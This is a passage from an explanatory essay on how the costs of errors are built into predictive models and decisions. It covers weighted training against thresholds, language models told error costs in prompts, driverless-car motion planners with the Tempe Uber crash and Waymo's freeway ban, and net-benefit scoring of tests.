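| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of photograph | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In predictions, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted ones for everything except infiltration. Decisions improved much less, with no clear gain for an enlarged heart or infiltration and almost none for cats. A better probability changes a decision only if it moves the patient across the threshold, and most improvements do not. Even the 5.8% gain for pneumonia is only on a mathematical score. The researchers chose the ratio of 99 to illustrate a large difference in how serious the two kinds of error are, without asking doctors or patients for it.

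Autor and colleagues explain the pattern by separating the task of learning to tell patients apart from the task of choosing an output based on what the model has learned about a patient. Weights correct the choice of output by pushing outputs up as far as the costs require. But they weaken the learning, because once nearly every output is close to 1, further distinctions barely reduce the loss. Making all the weights larger does not help, since engineers would have to offset the change by taking smaller training steps.

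This explanation also assumes that the visual features that separate patients at 10% from those at 50% help to separate 0.5% from 2%. Otherwise, confusing 10% with 50% would do no harm, because a hospital with a 1% threshold would treat both groups alike. The assumption seems likely to hold for X-rays, but the experiments do not test it separately.

A more mundane explanation is also possible. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so heavy weights made the result depend on a small number of images and their quirks. Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation and object that, if it were right, the unweighted model should beat the weighted one even without converting its outputs, but it lost. However, the unconverted outputs are optimized for a different target, so they would score badly on the weighted loss under either explanation. The practical advice is the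 same in both cases.

How far the advice extends is less certain. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that it would make little difference whether costs were applied in training or afterwards, and Autor and colleagues say that earlier experiments with two classes broadly support this. The clear losses they found from weighted training were in tasks with many classes. For an ordinary yes-or-no decision, weighted training may merely be an unnecessary complication.

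### When leaving costs out of training is best for everyone

A hospital usually knows its costs of error, but a company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals does not know each hospital's costs, which will differ. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asks when such a company should leave costs out of training altogether.

In Gans's model, training determines how far the predicted risks spread out around the average. A wider spread, if the data justify it, is more informative, but it takes more data, a larger model or longer training. If weighting the loss by the harm from each kind of error reduces the reward for spreading the predictions out, they will stay closer to the average. Gans proves that no user can gain from this narrower spread, however much harm each kind of error does them.

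In the earlier example of patients at 10% and 50%, weighted training might produce a model that puts three in ten of each group with the other group. Converted back to probabilities, its outputs are 22% and 38%. For a user who loses 3 from a miss and 2 from a false alarm, the threshold is 40%. With a model that separates the two groups correctly, this user acts only on the 50% group and loses 0.65 per patient on average. With the model that mixes them, no output reaches 40%, so the user never acts and loses 0.90. Changing the threshold later can't recover the difference, because the outputs no longer reliably show which group a patient belongs to. A user with a threshold of 5% acts on everyone under both models and is no worse off.

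The theorem assumes that one of the two models is more informative overall, but each might be better at different distinctions. The condition on the reward also needs checking whenever one of the weights is above 1, which is always the case when they are unequal and average 1. For a ratio of 99 to 1, those weights are 1.98 and 0.02. Gans's formulas then imply that weighted training gives more reward than ordinary training for fine distinctions between risks below 1%, and less for fine distinctions between risks above 1%. At a risk of 10%, the reward is less than a fifth of what ordinary training gives. Most of the X-ray patients probably had a pneumonia risk below 1%, so the theorem alone does not explain why weighted training did worse on them.

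Gans also makes an exception for users who cannot apply the threshold themselves. He cites Agarwal and colleagues, who gave radiologists well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system and found that many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. Using a probability takes attention, and a busy doctor may ignore a detailed score but follow a cruder one. In that case, weighted training is better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses.

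This exception applies only when nobody can change what the tool displays, but the builders often can. They can train for calibrated probabilities, apply the threshold inside the software and show the doctor a plain recommendation. The exception also doesn't apply to fully automated systems, because they have no doctor to burden.

Computer scientists pursue a similar goal called omniprediction, in which one predictor serves many loss functions. Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. It starts with a set of losses and a set of comparison rules, such as all simple scoring formulas. For every loss in the set, a user must be able to turn the predictor's outputs into actions that do nearly as well as the best comparison rule for that loss, without retraining. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of losses, it is enough for the predictor to be calibrated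 within each of a rich collection of overlapping subgroups. Calibration over the whole population is not enough, because a model that gives everyone the average risk meets that standard without distinguishing between people. The guarantee is relative to the chosen comparison rules, so a large model trained for one particular loss might still do better.

### The case for training towards the decision

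Two cost weights contain very little information about how people will use a model's predictions. Training towards the decision is more useful when a system has to find the best of many options.

Suppose an ambulance service forecasts the journey time on two routes and sends the driver along the one with the shorter forecast. The true times are 20 minutes on route 1 and 24 on route 2.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Average error | Route chosen | Minutes lost |
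|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 23 | 22 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Forecast B | 30 | 36 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Forecast A is far more accurate, but following it puts the ambulance on the slower route. Forecast B ranks the two routes correctly, even though its estimates for both are badly wrong.

In predict-then-optimise, forecasts are fed into a separate program that picks the best option. Engineers usually train the forecaster for accuracy and ignore the second stage. Decision-focused learning instead trains it on regret, which here is the minutes lost by taking the chosen route instead of the fastest one. Regret is hard to train on because it changes in jumps. Improving the forecast for route 1 from 23 minutes to 22.5 doesn't change the choice, so the training procedure gets no signal that the forecast has improved. Researchers therefore use smoother substitutes that fall gradually as the forecasts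 get closer to producing the right choice.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that a more accurate forecast can also produce more regret than a less accurate one at a single threshold. If the threshold is 10% and the true risk is 12%, a forecast of 9% leads to the wrong action, while a much less accurate forecast of 40% leads to the right one. The regret from the wrong action is small here, however, because it is proportional to the gap between the true risk and the threshold, which is only two percentage points.

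Errors matter more when the task is to choose one patient from a long list. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) examines the C-index, the measure researchers normally use to judge models of survival after a transplant. The C-index is the proportion of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, so a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

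In their example, 100 patients are waiting for one heart. The first would gain 1 unit of benefit from it, the second 2, and so on up to 100. A model ranks patients 2 to 100 perfectly but wrongly puts patient 1 at the top. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for a C-index of 0.98, while the best models for heart transplants score around 0.6. Yet giving the heart to its top-ranked patient achieves 1% of the possible benefit, and choosing a patient at random would achieve about 50% on average. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that an imperfect C-index can never guarantee a better result than a random draw.

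The proof concerns the worst case. It shows that the C-index cannot rule out current models doing as badly as chance, but it does not show that they do, because real models rarely make a single disastrous error in exactly the wrong place.

Zilberstein and colleagues propose using a measure from web search that gives most credit for what appears at the top of a list. In its simplest form, it divides the benefit to the model's first choice by the benefit to the best candidate, which gives 0.01 in the example. Following a model that scores 0.8 guarantees at least 80% of the possible benefit on those patients. Training for this measure requires knowing how long each past recipient survived, but many were still alive when their records ended. They therefore use an existing survival model to estimate the missing years, then train a new model to get the top of the ranking right.

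This improved the score by 50% to 100% on historical American data. The researchers estimate that the gain would add nearly 50,000 years of life annually, assuming that there are 4,000 transplants a year, that hearts last 12 years, and that doubling the score doubles survival. It is hard to believe that giving the same hearts to different people would add 12 years to the average recipient's life. Also, the training target was survival after the transplant, so a policy based on it alone would ignore who was about to die waiting.

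These results conflict less with those of Autor and colleagues than they appear to. If a model gave the true expected benefit for every patient, the right patients would be at the top of its list and it would not need to be trained for anything else. Training towards the decision helps because real models make errors, and some matter more than others. But a model trained on a narrow target may learn less overall. A sensible compromise is to start with a general survival model and then concentrate training on the top of the list.

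The other drawback of applying values in training is that they are harder to change later. A hospital that changes its mind about false alarms can adjust a threshold in a minute, but if the goal is in the training loss, the builders have to retrain and retest the model. The American lung network can change its weights without changing its survival forecasts, because it applies the weights after making the forecasts.

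### Stating the costs to a language model

Builders can also leave the decision to a language model and state in the prompt how serious each kind of error is. This requires no retraining, but the model may not follow the instruction. Tests from late 2025 and 2026 give mixed results, which depend on the model, the task and even the wording of the prompt.

The earlier results were discouraging. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found the leading models of the time "effectively penalty-blind". In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never refused, even on a very hard exam where they were usually wrong. Telling them to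 use their confidence to decide whether to answer made no real difference.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' choices and applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence. On the hard exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for refusing every question, because the threshold relied on stated confidence that was far too high.

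More capable models did better in a medical test. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reused cases on which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had missed about half of the emergencies. They asked each model in separate queries for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation, then calculated the cost ratio that best explained its recommendations. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning, with stated cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

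With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models stayed close to the stated ratio over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so with hardly any reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the ratio.

When the prompt did not specify how bad one kind of error was relative to the other, every model still behaved as though it had a ratio, which varied with the model and the level of reasoning. A clinic that specifies no ratio therefore gets a threshold that nobody chose. This may account for much of ChatGPT Health's poor result. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, ranked patients by urgency well when it used reasoning. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies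 it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals. The researchers could not test the service itself, whose instructions are secret.

Small models are much less reliable. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four older models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient was at high or low risk of diabetes. They stated the costs of a missed case and a false alarm in three wordings. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly both when a missed case cost more and when a false alarm did. Both were larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers rephrased it. With one wording, raising the cost of a missed case made a model *less* likely to call patients high-risk. Measurements inside the models showed that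 they represented both the patient's risk and which error was worse, but did not combine them properly.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on 20 kinds of decision. One case describes a student who has passed no courses. Needless support counts as a loss of 100 and a missed dropout as a loss of 1,000, so the college should offer support if the risk of dropout is above about 9%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Mentioning the losses also changed the models' probability estimates, although the student's record was the same. Dyrland and colleagues warned about this confusion of likelihood with value.

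The researchers improved the models' decisions by training them further to keep their original probability and work through the costs step by step. Three of the six then made the wrong choice in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording, but mistakes were more common when the problem took an unfamiliar form. The models also became better at identifying which costs the prompt included or left out. Before training and without step-by-step reasoning, they did this correctly in 11% to 43% of cases. Afterwards, five of the six did so in at least 93%.

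*Honesty over Accuracy* took a more direct approach, putting the penalty for wrong answers into the training reward. The resulting models were suitably cautious or bold, but training a separate model for each penalty worked better than telling one model to adapt. Relying on separate models is the usual drawback of putting values into training, and it matters most for a service whose users would be harmed to different degrees by a wrong answer.

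It is safer for a hospital to ask the language model only for a probability and apply the threshold outside the model. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated in the triage test but good at ranking patients. They suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and choose the cut-off that gives the lowest total loss on those cases. This works even if the probabilities are systematically too high or too low, as long as the error stays the same over time.

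Asking a model to judge for itself how serious a mistake would be is a poor substitute. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which they should have declined to answer. Language models set the penalty for each wrong answer to an answerable question by judging how serious the mistake was, and on a sample their judgments had a correlation of 0.71 with people's. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 to 0.73, largely because it declined far more of the questions it should have declined. When four models were told to consider the risk of each question before answering, two improved clearly and two hardly at all. A reminder that they were allowed to refuse helped all four.

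### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes a yes-or-no decision, and the costs may change or differ between people | Decision-stage adjustment | Calibration on recent local cases |
| The costs are fixed, and weighted training wins a direct comparison on unseen cases | Weighted training | Whether 0.5 is still the right cut-off |
| Staff lack the time or training to use probabilities | Decision-stage adjustment, with the software applying the threshold and showing a recommendation | Whether staff follow the recommendation |
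| The system picks a few people or options from many | Training towards the decision, starting from a good general model | Quality at the top of the ranking, and whether the target is what people value |
| One model serves many organisations with different costs | Training without cost weights, then a threshold for each organisation | Calibration within subgroups as well as overall |
| A language model assesses the case | A probability from the model, with the threshold applied outside it | The cut-off, on cases that experts have reviewed |
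| A language model has to make the decision itself | Costs stated in the prompt, with reasoning switched on | Whether decisions shift correctly across several ratios and wordings |
| Nobody has stated the costs | None until someone elicits them | Who should be asked |

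## Setting the costs of error in driverless cars

A driverless car chooses its path many times a second, and usually nobody checks the choice before the car acts on it. So its engineers have to decide in advance how bad it would be to hit someone, brake unnecessarily or arrive late. They build these values into a program called a motion planner. Other software identifies nearby objects for the planner and predicts where each will go next.

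### How a planner scores a path

The planner generates many paths that the car could take over the next few seconds and gives each one a cost. The car starts along the cheapest, and a moment later the planner begins again. A simple cost function multiplies the chance of a collision by the severity of the injuries, then adds penalties for delay, discomfort and breaking traffic rules. Each item has a weight. (Studies of what drivers pay to save time could supply the one for delay.)

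In this example with invented numbers, an object ahead has a 1% chance of being a person and is otherwise a plastic bag. Injury is scored from 0 to 1. The planner adds a penalty of 1,000 for each unit of expected injury, 0.2 for each second of delay, 10 for crossing a solid line and w for each metre per second squared of braking.

| Path | Injury if the object is a person | Delay | Braking | Cost |
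|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.8 | None | None | 8 |
| Slow down gently | 0.4 | 2 seconds | 2 m/s² | 4.4 + 2w |
| Brake hard | 0 | 5 seconds | 7 m/s² | 1 + 7w |
| Swerve across the solid line | 0 | None | None | 10 |

When w is 0.5, braking hard has the lowest loss, at 4.5. When w is 1, slowing down gently has the lowest loss, at 6.4. When w is 2, carrying on does. If the car could only carry on or brake hard, it would brake once the chance that a person was present exceeded 0.6% when w is 0.5, or 1.9% when w is 2.

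If w, the weight given to needless braking, is so low that a car brakes hard at a 1% chance of hitting a person, the car will stop for 99 bags for every person, and the driver behind may not stop in time. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars, it counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the test cars. In 25 of them, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The investigators do not say how many of these followed needless braking, but w should cover injuries to other people as well as the passenger's comfort.

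Engineers can also rank the rules instead of adding up weights. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe this approach at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. With a complete ranking, the planner compares paths on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. Avoiding a collision ranks above staying on the right side of a solid line, so the car may cross the line to miss an obstacle.

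Ranking the rules avoids having to decide how many solid-line crossings are as bad as one collision, but it needs care when the outcome is uncertain. If the top rule were to minimise the *chance* of a collision, the best choice would nearly always be to stay parked. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The order of the rules is also a value judgement. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault takes priority over avoiding collisions that other people cause, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That order protects the company from liability, but it protects people only when the collision that would be the car's fault is also the more harmful one.

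### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
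|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | It predicts a bicycle directly in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
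| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the wheel |

Uber had built in the delay for emergencies that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that the delay had begun. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

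When the delay ended, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gradually. By then the hazard had lasted a full second, so fear of a false alarm was a weaker reason not to brake hard. The rule also ignored severity, treating hitting someone at 39 mph as no worse than hitting them at 20.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at 0.71 g from the moment the delay began would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. Braking at 0.92 g, which the police found the car could do on that road, might just have stopped it in time. Both figures assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, which Uber's limit on abrupt changes would have prevented. With that limit in force, the car would probably still have been doing over 30 mph at impact. So the limit, which made the ride smoother, accounted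 for much of the danger even without the delay.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

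Error costs were only part of the problem. For 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, the software did not detect an emergency. Each time it changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met such people. Recognising Herzberg sooner would have helped more than any change to what the software did in the last second. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

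But perception will sometimes fail, and Uber had left emergencies to a human operator to reduce false alarms. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The NTSB cites consistent research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, phased out the delay, let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's system switched on.

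### Dividing risk among road users

Uber's settings spared the people inside the car from sudden braking but increased the risk to people outside it. A passenger and a pedestrian would fill in the table of utilities differently, much as a lender and a borrower would, but only the passenger is a customer. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) set out to divide the risk more fairly.

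Their planner calculates a risk to each road user for every path, by multiplying the chance of a collision by the expected harm. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on things such as speed, mass and the angle of impact. It ignores age and sex. The planner then combines four principles:

| Principle | Effect on a path's cost |
|---|---|
| Least overall risk | Adds the average risk across all road users |
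| Equal treatment | Adds the average gap in risk between pairs of road users |
| Priority for the worst-off | Adds a term for the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to anyone who helped to create the danger |

A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this limit only if every path is above it, and the planner then ignores comfort and delay.

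In a made-up example with one passenger and one cyclist, path A gives them risks of 1 and 9, and path B gives them risks of 6 and 5. Path A has the lower average risk, 5 against 5.5, and a planner that minimized only the passenger's risk would choose it too. But the gap between the two people's risks is 8 on path A and 1 on path B. If lowering the average and narrowing the gap have equal weight, and the other principles make no difference, path A adds up to 13 and path B to 6.5, so the car takes path B.

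Equal weights can also perversely favor a path that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody. On a path C where both risks are 6, the average is 6 and the gap is zero, so C ranks ahead of path B even though it is worse for the cyclist and no better for the passenger. Engineers could prevent this by discarding any such path.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those to people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. This suggests that a car can protect others without adding much risk for its passengers. Injuries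 in the simulated crashes broadly fitted this pattern, but there were few crashes, and the two planners' results for people outside the car were closer.

Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of their test because the simulated road users never reacted to the car. This is their most contentious principle. Herzberg was crossing illegally, so it would probably have given less weight to her safety. The researchers want to discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They never discount a person's risk completely, and they assign some responsibility to motor vehicles for their weight and speed. But they accept that software may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. They leave society to decide the weights and the maximum acceptable risk.

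### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) posed much starker choices in *The Moral Machine experiment*, the largest attempt to ask the public about driverless cars. Visitors to their website saw a car that could not avoid killing someone and chose who should die. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Respondents had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia than in one that included most of Latin America. A German government commission said in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age.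 Awad and colleagues did not think governments had to follow the survey, but warned that governments that did not would have to explain why.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the site could not choose equal treatment. In their own survey, 87.7% of people who had to choose between men and women saved the women. When other participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Awad and colleagues replied that the new option sounded better partly because, unlike the other two, it did not mention killing. They also reported that 585,531 visitors who had used sliders, on which the midpoint meant equality, still favoured the young and people crossing legally but wanted cars to ignore social status. The wording of the question evidently affects the answer, as it does with health states, and the preference for high-status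 people looks more like a bias than a considered value.

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that such dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out that the survey assumes the car recognises everyone and predicts who will die, both with complete certainty. The software in Tempe tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian.

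Awad and colleagues answer that society needs an agreed rule no matter how rare the dilemmas are. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) also defends the relevance of these dilemmas, and distinguishes forced choices about whom to harm from dilemmas in normal driving, such as how heavily to brake.

The survey gives little help with normal driving, which planners deal with constantly. An engineer cannot learn from it how much extra risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger ten seconds. A planner also does not necessarily need a separate rule for forced choices, since Geisslinger and colleagues' version takes the path with the lowest risk cost when every option is bad. The survey is more useful as evidence of which distinctions the public would find offensive.

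### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its latest safety analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, or 841 fewer. That implies roughly 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

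The human figure includes a 32% correction for crashes that drivers never report. Without it, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found an almost identical reduction of 81% in a smaller sample of about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that all crashes serious enough to report to the police ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

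The comparison may still overstate the cars' safety. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human figures also include drunk and tired drivers, so they do not show how the cars compare with sober, attentive ones. Even so, a gap this large is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the drivers they replace.

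### The freeway ban

Waymo's 82% figure covers only city streets. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in other states too.

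In April and May, 13 Waymo cars had already entered freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo told the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. It updated the software of 3,871 cars so that they would recognise construction zones better, slow down near suspected ones and give the zones higher priority. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June, but the new settings did not prevent the November incidents.

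Waymo says the November construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions, so it doesn't add to the crash rate, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if each of the 16 cars that entered a construction zone in April, May and November had a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a worker, there would be a 92% chance that none of them would hit one. The DMV was right to judge the risk without waiting for an injury, especially because freeway collisions tend to be more severe.

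### Costs that a crash rate leaves out

Other harms never appear in crash statistics. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. If a fire engine arrives late, the people who suffer may be streets away from the car that caused the delay. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists cars that shut down during a power cut, entered flooded streets or passed school buses stopped with their lights flashing. It also quotes a passenger who thought he and his fiancée were about to die as their car sped through a construction zone with police behind it.

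Preventing crashes can raise some of these costs. A car that stops whenever its software is unsure will hit fewer people, but it will also strand more passengers and block more ambulances. Engineers who judged their planner only by its crash rate would set the cost of needless stopping too low. In the plastic bag example, w would have to include the harm to anyone waiting for help further down the road.

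Both the number of crashes and the rate per mile matter to residents. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per mile are falling, but that its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. Whether the streets became more dangerous depends on how many of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, which neither figure measures.

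### What companies and regulators disclose

Geisslinger and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can inspect their weights. Companies with cars on the road have revealed much less. Censi and colleagues explain how nuTonomy ranked its rules, but say that their examples are not the precise specification the company used. The public learned of Uber's one-second delay and braking limits through the investigation of a death. In its recall notice, Waymo admitted that a priority may have been wrong, but did not say which hazards the software had put first, or by how much.

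Waymo has voluntarily disclosed one setting. Its cars keep to posted freeway speed limits, though the company says this could change, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. One early passenger liked the ride but wished the car would go faster.

Publishing every weight might not help much, because a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale it multiplies, as the American lung score showed. Regulators could learn more by running a company's software on a fixed set of recorded scenes to find how high the probability that an object is a person must be before the car brakes. The DMV similarly requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

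Even the basic figures are incomplete. American companies generally have to report their driverless cars' crashes, but not how many miles the cars drive. The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because it publishes its mileage voluntarily.

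## Scoring a model by the decisions it improves

Judging a driverless car only by its crashes leaves out the harm from needless stops. The usual scores for predictive models have a related weakness. Some ignore how bad each kind of error is, and others weigh the errors by a ratio that nobody chose. Net benefit is a score that weighs them by the ratio the people concerned would accept.

Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, take two tests for the same disease.

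| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 90 | 60 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 300 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 91% |
| F1 score | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Area under the curve | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Test B is much more accurate than test A. But a doctor who told all 1,000 patients they were healthy would also be much more accurate than test A, at 90%, while missing all 100 patients who were sick.

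F1 combines the share of ill patients that a test finds with the share of its positive results that are correct. It leaves out the healthy patients the test correctly clears, so it depends on which group we call positive. If we called the healthy patients positive instead, A's F1 would rise to 0.79 and B's to 0.95, although every patient would still be classified the same way.

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Here A has a slightly higher AUC.

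B scores higher on accuracy and F1, while A has the higher AUC. A finds 30 more ill patients than B but raises 250 more false alarms. Whether that makes A better depends on how bad patients consider a miss compared with a false alarm, which none of the three scores reflects.

Accuracy can also make a useful model look worthless. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained three models to identify people who had ever misused prescription opioids, as 11.7% of their survey sample had. The most accurate model missed 61.5% of the cases and was right 86.7% of the time, while flagging nobody would have been right 88.3% of the time. But these figures imply that, per 1,000 people, the model finds 45 cases and raises 61 false alarms. That is better than flagging nobody if a miss is at least 1.4 times as bad as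 a false alarm, and the researchers trained the model with that ratio set at three.

### Net benefit

Compared with treating nobody, each true positive gains c_FN and each false positive loses c_FP. The total gain is therefore

TP × c_FN − FP × c_FP

Dividing by c_FN and by the number of patients, n, gives the gain per patient, measured in true positives:

TP/n − (FP/n) × c_FP/c_FN

The threshold formula, t = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), can be rearranged to show that c_FP/c_FN equals t/(1 − t). That leaves

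net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

In *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from the four utilities. The formula needs no separate terms for missed cases or for healthy people correctly left alone. These people would also go untreated if the doctor treated nobody, so they add nothing to the comparison.

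At a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts for one-ninth (0.1/0.9) of a true positive. Test A has a net benefit of 0.090 − 0.300/9 = 0.057, and test B has 0.060 − 0.050/9 = 0.054. Using A instead of B is equivalent to finding about two more ill patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, a false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive. A's net benefit falls to 0.015 and B's only to 0.048, so B is clearly better.

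The AUC and net benefit agree at a threshold of 10% because 10% of the patients here are ill. When tests give only yes-or-no answers, ranking them by AUC gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit at a threshold equal to the share of patients who are ill. But how common a disease is does not determine how bad it is to miss.

### Drawing a decision curve

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, repeats this calculation across a range of thresholds:

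1. State the decision that the model will inform, such as whether to do a biopsy.
2. Choose the range of thresholds that reasonable people facing that decision might hold.
3. At each threshold, count the true and false positives that would result from treating everyone at or above it, and calculate the net benefit.
4. Do the same for treating everyone and for treating no one.
5. Plot net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each option.

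Treating no one always scores 0. Treating everyone makes every ill patient a true positive and every healthy one a false positive. If P is the share of patients who are ill, its net benefit is

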